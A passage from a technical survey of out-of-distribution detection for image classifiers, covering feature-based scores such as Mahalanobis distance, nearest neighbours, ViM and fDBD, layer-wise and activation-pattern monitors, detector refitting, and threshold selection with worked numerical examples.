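On the ResNet-50, newer methods almost always do better than older ones. Most of that improvement disappears when the results are averaged over all eight networks. MSP, the oldest method, then has a higher AUROC than energy on both near-OOD and far-OOD pictures, and it matches SCALE on the near-OOD pictures and is slightly ahead of it on the far-OOD ones. ReAct still helps, though much less than on the network for which Sun and colleagues designed it. The near-OOD figures for the ResNet-50 are lower than Xu and colleagues' partly because Regmi added ImageNet-O, whose creators selected pictures that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence.

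AdaSCALE's lead is large, but Regmi tuned its percentile range separately for each network. Tuning only the upper limit reduced the average AUROCs slightly, to 0.797 and 0.918, but still requires suitable validation pictures. AdaSCALE takes 2.9 times as long as SCALE when it uses gradients to choose the pixels and about 1.6 times as long when it chooses them at random. Regmi did not test RAS, and Guglielmo and Masana did not test AdaSCALE, so it is still unclear which does better on newer networks.

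The simple scores also work well when the classifier learns its classes in stages. Gupta and colleagues tested 14 detectors on CIFAR-100 classifiers trained this way, using 15 training methods. MSP, maximum logit, energy and the entropy of the class probabilities were the most reliable across most of the training methods. Scores that depend on stored class statistics, such as the Mahalanobis distance, did much worse, probably because the features change as the network learns.

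For a fixed convolutional network with rectified features, SCALE is a good first choice and adds almost no computation. ReAct or RAS is safer if some of the final features are negative, which a builder can check with a handful of pictures. MSP is worth computing in either case, because a more elaborate score that cannot beat it on the builder's own pictures probably does not suit the network.

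## Computing a score from the classifier's features

The last layer reduces hundreds or thousands of features to one number per class, called a logit. A detector based on the features can use information that the logits lack. Such detectors usually compare a new picture's features with those of the training pictures.

### What the last layer discards

The logits are $z = We + b$, so adding a vector that $W$ maps to zero to the features $e$ doesn't change the logits. In the five-feature example from the previous section, only the "cat" logit uses $e_1$ and $e_2$, and it adds them. The cat's features of 2.5, 1.5, 2, 0 and 0 therefore give the same logits as features of 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0. A raccoon with the second set of features would have the same logits as the cat, but its feature vector would be 2.1 away from the cat's.

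Real networks discard much more information when they compute logits from features. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so its features can vary in at least 1,048 directions without affecting any logit. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features and ten logits, which leaves at least 502 such directions. This extra information helps only if OOD images differ from ID images in those directions, and sometimes the features of the two groups overlap too.

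### Mahalanobis distance

Features vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring distance along each direction in units of the usual variation in that direction. Lee and colleagues applied it to OOD detection in 2018, modelling the features of each class as a normal distribution.

The builder stores the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread of features around their class means. The score for a new picture is the negative squared distance to the nearest mean:

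$$s(x) = -\min_k M_k(x), \qquad M_k(x) = (e - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e - \mu_k)$$

Computing $M_k$ naively for 1,000 classes and 2,048 features takes about four billion multiplications, as many as running the ResNet-50 itself. The builder can reduce this to about six million by multiplying the class means by a square root of $\Sigma^{-1}$ in advance and having the detector multiply each new feature vector by the same matrix. $M_k$ is then an ordinary squared distance between the transformed vectors.

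Inverting the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ can be unstable, because directions with almost no variation in the training data get enormous weights. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) add a constant $C$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ before inverting it. With $C = 0$, the result is the plain Mahalanobis distance, and with a very large $C$, it ranks pictures almost as ordinary distance would. After scaling each feature to unit variance, they found that $C = 1$ worked well on all their networks.

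The relative Mahalanobis distance, the RMDS of the earlier comparisons, is a correction for near-OOD pictures that Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed in 2021. The builder also fits a single normal distribution to all training features, ignoring the classes. If $M_0(x)$ is the squared distance under that distribution, the score is

$$s(x) = -\min_k \left(M_k(x) - M_0(x)\right)$$

Directions that have nothing to do with the classes add similar amounts to $M_k$ and $M_0$, so subtracting $M_0$ from $M_k$ largely cancels them. Suppose an unusual picture of a cat has a squared distance of 50 from the cats and 55 from the training set as a whole, while a picture of a fox has 45 and 42. The plain distance ranks the fox as more typical. The relative distances are −5 for the cat and 3 for the fox, which correctly ranks the cat as more typical. The correction requires a second matrix, which adds about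 four million multiplications per picture.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues introduced a detector in 2022 that makes no assumption about the shape of a class. The builder stores the features of the training pictures, each scaled to length one. For a new picture, the detector scales the features in the same way and finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored vector:

$$s(x) = -\lVert \hat e - \hat e_{(k)} \rVert$$

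The stored features take about 100 megabytes for CIFAR-10 and 10.5 gigabytes for ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. An exhaustive search of the ImageNet features needs 2.6 billion multiplications per picture. Using a random 1% of the training pictures cuts both memory and search time by a factor of a hundred and works nearly as well. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) reproduces ImageNet results from Sun, Ming and colleagues in which the average FPR95 was 54.0% with all training pictures and $k = 1{,}000$, and 54.3% with the 1% sample and $k = 10$.

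### A fox between two groups of cats

A network with two features might have a training set of eight cat pictures. Four were taken from the front and have features (−4, 0), (−2, 0), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The other four were taken from the side and have features (4, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). A new picture of a cat has features (3, 0), in the middle of the side views. A picture of a fox has features (0, 0), between the two groups.

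The mean of the training cats is also (0, 0), and the variances are 9.5 and 0.5, with no covariance. The squared Mahalanobis distance is $3^2/9.5 = 0.95$ for the cat and 0 for the fox. The fox therefore gets the best possible score for a cat, although no training cat is close to it. The new cat is 1 away from its nearest training picture and the fox is 2 away from its nearest, so a nearest-neighbour score (here without scaling to length one) ranks them correctly.

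A single stray training picture can distort the nearest-neighbour distance. If the training set also contained a stray picture at (0, 0), the fox's nearest neighbour would be at distance 0, though the second nearest would still be 2 away. This is why $k$ is usually larger than one. But if $k$ exceeds the number of training pictures in a rare class, even typical members of that class will seem far from their neighbours.

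The two distances can complement each other. Rajasekaran and colleagues report results for both with a CIFAR-10 classifier. On photographs of house numbers, their regularised Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.927 for nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-100 pictures, which are much closer to the training data, nearest neighbours did better, with 0.897 compared with 0.828. The scores also differ in their inputs, since the Mahalanobis score uses the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer of the network and the nearest-neighbour score uses the final features.

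COMBOOD combines nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances. With $d$ for the nearest-neighbour distance and $n$ for the number of features, its score is $-\sqrt{n}\log d$ plus the logarithm of the normal density on which the Mahalanobis distance is based. Rajasekaran and colleagues say they avoided weights that a user would have to choose, though $\sqrt{n}$ acts as a weight. Compared with nearest neighbours alone, the combination helped mostly with far-OOD images, which are easier to detect. Far-OOD AUROC rose from 0.930 to 0.946 on CIFAR-10, from 0.824 to 0.859 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.980 to 0.984 on ImageNet. Near-OOD AUROC rose by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but fell from 0.802 to 0.788 on CIFAR-100.

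### ViM: an extra logit for the unexplained part

Wang, Li and colleagues introduced ViM (virtual-logit matching) in 2022. It combines features and logits, and relies on the tendency of training features to vary mainly within a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the feature vector.

1. The builder shifts the features so that the constants $b$ disappear from the last layer, and finds the $D$ directions in which the training features vary most.
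2. For each training picture, the builder computes the residual $r$, the part of the shifted feature vector outside those directions.
3. The builder sets a scale $\alpha$, the average top logit divided by the average length of $r$, so that residuals and logits have comparable sizes.
4. For a new picture, the detector computes $\alpha\lVert r \rVert$ and adds it to the logits as the score of an imaginary extra class. The softmax probability of that class indicates how likely the picture is to be OOD.

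Ranking pictures by this probability is the same as ranking them by

$$s(x) = \log \sum_k \exp(z_k) - \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

which is the energy score minus a penalty for the residual. Suppose $\alpha$ is 3, and the residuals of the cat and the raccoon from the previous section have lengths 1.8 and 3. The extra logits are then 5.4 and 9. The cat's energy score of 6.01 becomes 0.61, and the raccoon's 5.51 becomes −3.49. The extra class gets a probability of 35% for the cat and 97% for the raccoon, whose energy scores had differed by only half a point.

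If $D$ is too small, the residual includes ordinary variation among known pictures, and if $D$ is too large, little is left in the residual to measure.

### fDBD: distance to the decision boundaries

Liu and Qin's detector, fDBD, measures how far the features would have to move before the classifier changed its label. Finding the exact distance to another class's region is slow, because the region can have many sides. But to reach class $c$, the features must at least cross the boundary where its logit equals that of the current label $y$. The distance to that boundary is

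$$D_c(x) = \frac{z_y - z_c}{\lVert w_y - w_c \rVert}$$

where $w_c$ is the row of $W$ for class $c$. This can't exceed the true distance, and for the nearest boundary it is exact. Liu and Qin measured a relative error below 1.5%. The classifier has already computed the numerator, and the builder can compute all the denominators in advance, so the formula added no measurable time to the 0.53 milliseconds that a CIFAR-10 classifier took per picture. Finding the distance by repeated optimisation took 992 milliseconds.

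Known pictures tend to lie further from the boundaries, but the distance also grows as features move away from the mean $\mu$ of all training features, for ID and OOD pictures alike. Liu and Qin therefore divide by the distance from that mean:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{c \ne y} \frac{D_c(x)}{\lVert e - \mu \rVert}$$

In the five-feature example, the denominator of $D_c$ is 1.80 between "cat" and "dog" and 2 between "cat" and "truck". Let the training mean be (0.8, 0.5, 1.3, 1.7, 2).

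| Picture | Distance to "dog" | Distance to "truck" | Average | Distance from mean | fDBD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.77 | 3.00 | 2.89 | 3.36 | 0.86 |
| Raccoon | 2.77 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 4.72 | 0.59 |
| Handwriting | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.29 |

The average distance is nearly the same for the raccoon and the cat, but the raccoon's one very strong activation puts it much further from the mean. Dividing the average distance by the distance from the mean therefore gives the raccoon a clearly lower score. On ImageNet, this division raised the average AUROC from 0.865 to 0.893. Distance from the mean alone averaged 0.518, barely better than chance.

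### Cost and accuracy compared

The next table works out the costs for an ImageNet ResNet-50, with four bytes per stored number and 1,000 main directions for ViM.

| Detector | Stored data | Memory | Multiplications per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class means, one matrix | 25 MB | 6 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Class means, overall mean, two matrices | 42 MB | 10 million |
| Nearest neighbours, all pictures | All training features | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion |
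| Nearest neighbours, 1% sample | Sampled training features | 105 MB | 26 million |
| ViM | Residual directions, scale | 9 MB | 2 million |
| fDBD | Denominators, overall mean | 4 MB | A few thousand |

Measured times depend heavily on the program and the hardware. In Liu and Qin's ImageNet comparison, fDBD took 6.81 milliseconds and MSP took 7.04, although MSP requires less computation. Liu and Qin copied the MSP figure from Sun, Ming and colleagues, so small differences in that comparison don't show which method is faster. Their CIFAR-10 times are easier to compare.

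| Score | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.53 ms | 0.901 | 60.8% | 0.820 | 67.0% |
| Energy | 0.53 ms | 0.918 | 44.9% | 0.862 | 58.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 2.83 ms | 0.870 | 36.4% | 0.552 | 87.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.95 ms | 0.942 | 33.7% | 0.850 | 54.0% |
| ViM | 0.70 ms | 0.941 | 32.2% | 0.859 | 62.9% |
| fDBD | 0.53 ms | 0.942 | 31.1% | 0.893 | 51.2% |

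On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours, ViM and fDBD were practically tied, and all three clearly beat the output scores. On ImageNet, results varied widely with the kind of picture, which the averages don't show. On textures, nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 11.8% and fDBD had 37.5%, but on iNaturalist nearest neighbours had 59.0% and fDBD had 40.2%. Neither test included near-OOD pictures. On a vision transformer, the three methods were again close, with AUROCs from 0.918 to 0.929. The plain Mahalanobis distance was little better than chance on ImageNet. The relative version is a better starting point for a distance of this type, because it performed well across Krumpl and colleagues' classifiers.

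Better features can matter more than a better formula. Liu and Qin also tested networks trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class pictures together and pushes those of different classes apart. The nearest-neighbour score's FPR95 fell from 33.7% to 12.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.0% to 38.5% on ImageNet, and fDBD improved about as much. Editing the features with SCALE's multiplier also lowered fDBD's FPR95 on ImageNet, from 51.2% to 20.9%.

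### Evidence in earlier layers

A classifier's later layers may remove colour, texture or background that does not help to separate the known classes, even if it would readily show that a picture is out-of-distribution. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) plotted features of a CIFAR-10 classifier in two dimensions. In the final layer, the known pictures formed ten clusters with unknown pictures among them, while in a well-chosen earlier layer they formed one compact group with the unknown pictures around it.

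An early layer produces a stack of two-dimensional maps, called channels, which contain too many numbers for most outlier detectors. Abdelzad and colleagues average the absolute values in each channel. For channel $k$ of width $w$ and height $h$,

$$q_k = \frac{1}{wh} \sum_{i=1}^{w} \sum_{j=1}^{h} |f_{ijk}|$$

One method fits a one-class support vector machine to averages of a layer's features. The machine learns a boundary around the training data and needs no out-of-distribution (OOD) examples to do so. The method repeats this for every layer and keeps the one with the lowest detection error on a single OOD dataset. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, each of four OOD datasets led to the thirteenth residual layer. The same architecture trained on CIFAR-100 did best with the ninth, so the choice of layer does not carry over from one classifier to another.

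With TinyImageNet as OOD and CIFAR-10 as ID, the early-layer detector had an FPR95 of 7.9% on this ResNet, against 36.2% for MSP, 19.9% for ODIN and 68.4% for a Mahalanobis score near the output. These results may make early layers look better than they are, because Abdelzad and colleagues had shrunk the TinyImageNet pictures to CIFAR size, and resizing can leave traces that an early layer picks up easily. They did not test near-OOD pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A detector sensitive to texture and colour may also reject a picture of a dog in fog that the classifier could have recognised.

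### Testing several layers at once

Choosing one layer in advance is risky, because a fox might stand out in a late layer and a page of handwriting in an early one. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, present MLOD, a method that uses several layers. Scores from different layers have different scales, so MLOD converts each one to a p-value, the share of held-out ID pictures that score no higher than the new picture at that layer. A p-value of 0.03 means that only 3% of the held-out pictures look at least as unusual at that layer.

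Rejecting a picture if any layer has a p-value below 0.05 does not work well. Each layer would wrongly reject 5% of ID pictures, and with five independent layers the total would be

$$1 - 0.95^5 = 22.6\%$$

MLOD instead combines the p-values with one of five standard statistical procedures. Fisher's method, which gave the lowest FPR95, adds up their logarithms:

$$F = -2\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_i$$

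With four independent layers, $F$ exceeds 15.5 for 5% of ID pictures. If a picture of a fox has p-values of 0.08, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.07, no single layer would reject it at the 0.05 level, but MLOD rejects it because $F$ is 20.6. If a picture of a cat has p-values of 0.04, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the first layer alone would reject it, but MLOD accepts it because $F$ is 9.6.

The layers of a network are not independent, because each computes its output from the previous layer's output. The theoretical threshold of 15.5 may therefore reject more than 5% of ID pictures. A builder can avoid this problem by setting the threshold for $F$ on held-out ID pictures, as with any other score.

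Li and colleagues tested MLOD on ResNet-18 classifiers with a nearest-neighbour score and $k = 50$.

| Layers and procedure | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 24.09% | 0.958 | 67.84% | 0.834 |
| All, Fisher | 7.47% | 0.969 | 34.76% | 0.933 |
| All, Cauchy | 9.53% | 0.978 | 41.63% | 0.928 |
| All, Benjamini–Hochberg | 10.72% | 0.845 | 45.61% | 0.888 |

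The Cauchy procedure, which tolerates dependence between layers better, had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10. Benjamini–Hochberg and two variants lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 but also lowered AUROC. These procedures compare the sorted p-values with increasing thresholds, which suits yes-or-no decisions better than ranking images.

The large gain seems to depend on the nearest-neighbour score. On another CIFAR-10 network, with a classifier at each of five depths, Fisher's method lowered FPR95 only from 50.2% to 48.8% with MSP and from 32.0% to 29.1% with energy. The classifiers at every depth separate the same classes, so their outputs probably add less than features do. All the OOD sets contained house numbers, textures or scenes, and several sets were resized, so the caution about early layers applies here too. Nearest-neighbour search also needs a separate store of training features for each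 layer.

### Activation patterns and boxes

Some monitors record which feature values occurred in training and reject anything else, without computing a graded distance. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) reduce each unit in a layer to 1 if it is active and 0 if not. For each class, they store the patterns of all correctly classified training pictures. The monitor accepts a new picture only if its pattern differs from a stored pattern of the predicted class in at most $\gamma$ positions.

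In the five-feature example, the cat's pattern is 11100, the raccoon's is 10110 and the handwriting's is 11111. If 11100 is the only stored pattern for "cat", the raccoon and the handwriting each differ from it in two positions. The monitor rejects both with $\gamma = 1$ and accepts both with $\gamma = 2$. It ignores the size of the activations, so the raccoon's $e_4$ of 0.1 counts as much as its $e_1$ of 4.7.

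Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in binary decision diagrams, which represent large sets compactly. Checking a pattern takes time proportional to the number of monitored units, however many patterns the set contains. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units, so for larger layers the builder monitors only the units that most affect the class scores.

On a classifier of handwritten digits with an error rate of 1.19%, the monitor with $\gamma = 0$ flagged 7.66% of validation pictures. The classifier had mislabelled 10.7% of those, which accounts for roughly 69% of all its errors. With $\gamma = 2$, the monitor flagged 0.6% of pictures, of which 31.7% were mislabelled, or about 16% of the errors. With a larger $\gamma$, a flagged picture is more likely to be mislabelled, but the monitor misses more errors. These tests contained only known classes, so they do not show how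 well the monitor detects new ones.

Cheng and colleagues stress that the monitor never wrongly flags a pattern as new, since every flagged pattern is absent from the stored set. But a new pattern does not necessarily mean a classification error. Even with $\gamma = 2$, the classifier correctly labeled more than two thirds of the flagged digits.

Outside-the-Box, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling introduced in 2020, uses the numerical values of the features. For each class, the builder stores the smallest and largest training value of every feature. These ranges form a box, and the monitor rejects a new picture if any of its features falls outside the box for the predicted class. One box per class requires two numbers per feature and no threshold. In the earlier example, a box around all eight training cats would run from −4 to 4 on one feature and from −1 to 1 on the other, so it would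 include the fox. The full method first groups each class's training pictures into clusters by their features and gives each cluster its own box, which would exclude the fox.

### Fitting only on correctly classified pictures

A single unusual training picture can greatly enlarge a box. If the classifier had mislabelled one more training cat, with features (0, 6), including it would have increased the area of the single box from 16 to 56. Guérin and colleagues' ResNet-34 mislabelled only 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, but in a two-dimensional plot many of these lay far from the rest of their class and made the boxes much larger.

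Guérin and colleagues fitted a version of the Outside-the-Box monitor without clusters, once to all training pictures and once to only the correctly classified ones. They compared the two fits in 54 test settings that included new classes, altered pictures and deliberate attacks. Using only correctly classified pictures raised average recall, the share of the classifier's errors that the monitor rejected, from 0.75 to 0.77. Precision, the share of rejected pictures that the classifier had got wrong, fell slightly but statistically significantly, and rounded to 0.68 in both cases.

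The gain is small but takes little extra work, since the builder already has the labels. It may not carry over to every detector, because Guérin and colleagues tested only boxes, and one extra picture hardly changes a class mean or the distance to the fiftieth neighbour. Removing training pictures that the classifier gets wrong makes sense if the detector should reject likely errors. If it should reject only unknown classes, removing them may cause more false rejections, because a misclassified cat still belongs to a known class. The risk is greater when the classifier gets many training pictures wrong.

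### Detectors with trained parts

General-purpose outlier detectors can replace a fixed distance. Besides the one-class support vector machine, a common choice is the isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values. A point far from the others ends up alone after few splits, which marks it as an outlier. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, fitted an isolation forest to class probabilities, though it can also be fitted to features. Its AUROC averaged 0.85 over five ID datasets, the same as for MSP, but on CIFAR-100 it was much worse (0.71 against 0.86).

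Diers and Pigorsch also trained gradient boosting, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to distinguish the class probabilities of known pictures from those of food photographs. The average AUROC rose to 0.92. Most of that gain came from one classifier of 196 car models, whose AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.99. On the other four datasets, the average rose only from about 0.90 to 0.91. They trained all the classifiers with label smoothing, which may have put MSP at a disadvantage.

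*Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hornauer and Belagiannis, 2022) trains a decoder, a network that turns the final features and the predicted class back into an image-sized map. The map should be blank for ID pictures. For each OOD training picture, the target is the pixel-by-pixel difference between that picture and the training picture of the predicted class with the most similar features. The stronger the map's average response to a new picture, the more likely the picture is to be OOD.

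On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the heatmaps reached an AUROC of 0.965, against 0.923 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.917 for energy. With Tiny ImageNet, the heatmaps and ReAct had similar AUROCs (0.853 and 0.855), but the heatmaps had a lower FPR95 (54.7% against 61.1%). The decoder had an advantage because it was trained on 10,000 or 20,000 OOD images, while the other methods were trained on none. In the CIFAR tests, using fewer than 10,000 lowered its performance, considerably on one of the two architectures. A ResNet's final features are averages over the whole image and retain little information about position, so a bright region in a heatmap is the decoder's estimate of a difference and may not mark the unfamiliar object.

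In *Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Mishra, Zhao and colleagues built a more elaborate detector for fetal ultrasound. The known classes were five views of the heart, and the unknown images showed the head, abdomen or femur. The two groups are hard to separate because the heart views differ from each other and other organs can look like a heart.

The detector reconstructs each picture with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise step by step. The classifier first predicts which view of the heart the picture shows. The detector then compresses the picture, adds noise and removes it again in 100 steps, guided by the predicted view and by features of the original picture. The reconstruction should resemble the original if it shows a heart, but if it shows an abdomen, the model still tends to produce a heart because it has only learned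 to produce hearts. The detector passes the original and the reconstruction through the classifier and uses the cosine similarity of their features as the score.

Mishra and colleagues' diffusion-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.776 on 7,471 test pictures, against 0.646 for the best of three other methods. The diffusion model scored 0.696 without guidance, 0.753 when guided by the predicted view, 0.774 when guided by image features, and 0.776 when guided by both. Adding the predicted view to the image features therefore barely changed AUROC, although it raised precision from 70.0% to 73.3%. Mishra and colleagues did not compare their detector with a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score on the same classifier's features, so it is hard to say whether 100 denoising steps per picture are worthwhile.

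### Refitting after the classifier changes

Guérin and colleagues point out that a network with different weights will probably make different errors, so its ideal monitor will differ too. How much the builder has to refit depends on which part of the classifier changed and what the detector uses from it.

| Detector | Only the last layer changed | The features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours | Nothing, if fitted on all training pictures | Means and matrices, or stored features |
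| ViM | Shift, main directions and scale | The same |
| fDBD | Denominators | Denominators and overall mean |
| Activation patterns, boxes | Selection of correct pictures, then patterns or boxes | The same |
| Early-layer detector | Nothing | Choice of layer, then the outlier model |
| MLOD with nearest neighbours | Nothing | Stored features and p-values for every changed layer |
| Heatmap decoder | Target maps and decoder | The same |
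| Diffusion model | Nothing in the model itself | Nothing in the model itself |

The diffusion model is the exception because Mishra and colleagues train it with the true labels and a separate feature extractor. A builder could update the classifier without retraining the diffusion model, as long as the set of heart views stays the same. The predicted views and the features used for comparison would still change, so the builder would have to reset the threshold, as with the other detectors.

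For most of these methods, refitting takes one pass of the training pictures through the new network, which requires much less computation than training it. The heatmap decoder needs a full new training run, including OOD pictures. If the features stay fixed, adding a class is easiest with nearest neighbours, because the builder only adds the new pictures' features to the store. With the Mahalanobis distance, the builder adds a class mean and updates the shared matrix.

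Refitting the detector requires the training pictures, which may be unavailable if privacy rules require their deletion or if someone else trained the classifier. Refitting is also easy to forget, because an outdated detector usually still returns a score without an error, since the feature vector has the same length as before. To prevent this, the program can store an identifier of the classifier's weights with the fitted data and stop with an error if it doesn't match the current classifier.

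## Setting thresholds and combining the two modules' verdicts

Developers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out in-distribution images. The system then rejects about 5% of the in-distribution images it receives, as long as they resemble the held-out ones. The threshold alone does not determine how many accepted labels are wrong or how many rejections are useful, because both also depend on how common out-of-distribution images are and how often the classifier makes mistakes.

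### What the 95% rule does to 10,000 pictures

Suppose a system receives 10,000 pictures, 500 of them OOD. Its detector has an FPR95 of 40%, so it accepts 95% of the 9,500 ID pictures and 40% of the 500 OOD pictures. The classifier correctly labels 92% of the accepted ID pictures. The last column repeats the calculation with 50 OOD pictures.

| | 500 OOD | 50 OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ID pictures | 9,025 | 9,452 |
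| Accepted OOD pictures | 200 | 20 |
| All accepted pictures | 9,225 | 9,472 |
| Errors among them | 922 (10.0%) | 776 (8.2%) |
| Rejected ID pictures | 475 | 498 |
| Rejected OOD pictures | 300 | 30 |
| All rejected pictures | 775 | 528 |
| Share of rejections that are OOD | 39% | 6% |

The detector's AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both cases, since neither depends on the share of OOD pictures. But with 50 OOD pictures, only about one in 18 rejected pictures shows an unknown object.

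Most of the accepted errors are the classifier's mistakes on known pictures. In the first case, a perfect OOD detector would remove 200 of the 922 errors. To remove more, the system also has to reject known pictures that the classifier would probably label wrongly.

The size of the held-out set matters less. If the builder sets the threshold on 1,000 held-out pictures, the true acceptance rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. With 100 pictures, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points.

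### Tuning the threshold on examples of errors

The 95% rule needs no examples of pictures to reject. A builder who has such examples can instead search for the threshold that best balances missed errors against false rejections. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tests which examples to use for this search. The monitors in the study had to reject out-of-model-scope (OMS) pictures, meaning any the classifier gets wrong, whether ID or OOD.

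They combined three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers), two networks and four scores (MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box), which gave 24 monitors. Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time: three sets of new classes, three covariate shifts and three kinds of adversarial attack. For each threat, Dang and colleagues set the threshold on four different collections of pictures:

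- ID pictures only, where the classifier's mistakes serve as the examples to reject
- ID pictures and examples of the threat itself
- ID pictures and examples of the eight other threats
- ID pictures and examples of all nine threats

The search also needs a measure to maximise. Precision and recall again refer to rejecting wrong labels, and specificity is the share of correct labels that the monitor accepts. In 116 of 864 runs, maximising F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, led to a threshold that rejected every test picture. Dang and colleagues therefore tried duplicating examples of the rarer kind before computing F1. They also tried the g-mean, $\sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$, which is zero if the monitor rejects everything. F1 with duplication gave higher recall, and the g-mean gave fewer false rejections.

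Thresholds worked best when the tuning set included the threat that the monitor later faced. Including the eight other threats did not make up for its absence. If the threat was unknown, it was best to tune on ID images alone and maximise the g-mean. Adding the other threats to a tuning set that already had the right one made the results worse, probably because images from such different sources have widely scattered scores. These comparisons rank the four tuning sets but do not show how large the differences are.

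Dang and colleagues also tested a version of the usual rule that accepts 95% of correctly labelled pictures. Maximising the g-mean gave better F1 and g-mean values with all four collections, while the 95% rule gave better precision and specificity. These results are only limited evidence against the 95% rule, because the g-mean weights the two error rates equally however rare wrong labels are. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 labels are correct. A threshold with a specificity of 95% and a recall of 40% has a g-mean of 0.62. A stricter threshold with a specificity of 80% and a recall of 75% has a g-mean of 0.77, but it withholds 1,350 more correct labels to catch 350 more errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm errors and rejections each cause.

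### Hard pictures and unknown pictures

A single threshold on a single score works poorly if the pictures to reject have little in common. In the previous sections, a blurred animal that could have been a cat or a dog had a high energy score and an MSP of 0.52, so the problem showed in its class probabilities. The raccoon had an MSP of 0.99, and the problem showed in its features, which were unlike those of any cat.

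Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, measured this difference on ResNet-50s they trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives the AUROC for separating correctly classified in-distribution images from three other groups.

| Score | Mislabelled ID | OOD, average of ten datasets | Near-OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
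| MSP | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.856 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.927 | 0.820 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.929 | 0.789 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.686 | 0.902 | 0.683 |

Energy and ViM are slightly better than MSP at finding OOD pictures on average, but much worse at finding the classifier's mistakes. On iNaturalist pictures, energy beat MSP in the usual test of all ID pictures against all OOD pictures. Xia and Bouganis found that energy separated OOD pictures from correctly classified ones no better than MSP did, and that it beat MSP by giving misclassified ID pictures higher scores. Those higher scores improve the result on an ordinary OOD benchmark, but they would also make the system accept more of the classifier's mistakes.

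MSP can also mislead because the classifier divides all its probability among the known classes, as Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) explain in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. Suppose a picture has a 90% chance of showing a fox, which is not a known class, a 9% chance of showing a cat and a 1% chance of showing a dog. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs should divide its probability 9 to 1, giving an MSP of 0.9. A picture that certainly shows a cat or a dog, with chances of 55% and 45%, has an MSP of 0.55. MSP therefore ranks the probable fox as safer. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some such problems no MSP threshold gives the best decisions.

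### The best rule for rejecting both

Selective classification with OOD data (SCOD) covers both kinds of rejection. The aim is to minimise the SCOD risk of Franc and colleagues, $(1-\alpha)\, R_S + \alpha\, \text{fpr}$, while accepting at least a share $\text{tpr}_{\min}$ of ID pictures. Here $R_S$ is the average loss on accepted ID pictures and $\text{fpr}$ is the share of OOD pictures accepted. In the example with 10,000 pictures, $R_S$ is 0.08, with a loss of 1 for each wrong label, and $\text{fpr}$ is 0.40, so the risk is 0.24 when $\alpha = 0.5$.

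The builder can train the classifier as if OOD pictures did not exist, as Theorem 1 showed. Theorem 2 gives the best selector for whatever classifier results. It uses two quantities:

$$r(x) = \sum_y p_I(y \mid x)\, \ell(y, h(x)), \qquad g(x) = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}$$

The first is the expected loss of the classifier's label if the picture is ID. When every wrong label has a loss of 1, this is the probability that the label is wrong. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often such a picture occurs among OOD pictures as among ID pictures.

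The derivation has three steps.

1. Some best selector accepts exactly a share $\text{tpr}_{\min}$ of ID pictures. If a selector accepts more, the builder can scale down all its acceptance probabilities by the same factor. $R_S$ stays the same, and $\text{fpr}$ can only fall.
2. With $\text{tpr}$ fixed, and $p_O(x)$ written as $g(x)\,p_I(x)$, the risk becomes

$$\int p_I(x)\, c(x) \left[\frac{1-\alpha}{\text{tpr}_{\min}}\, r(x) + \alpha\, g(x)\right] dx$$

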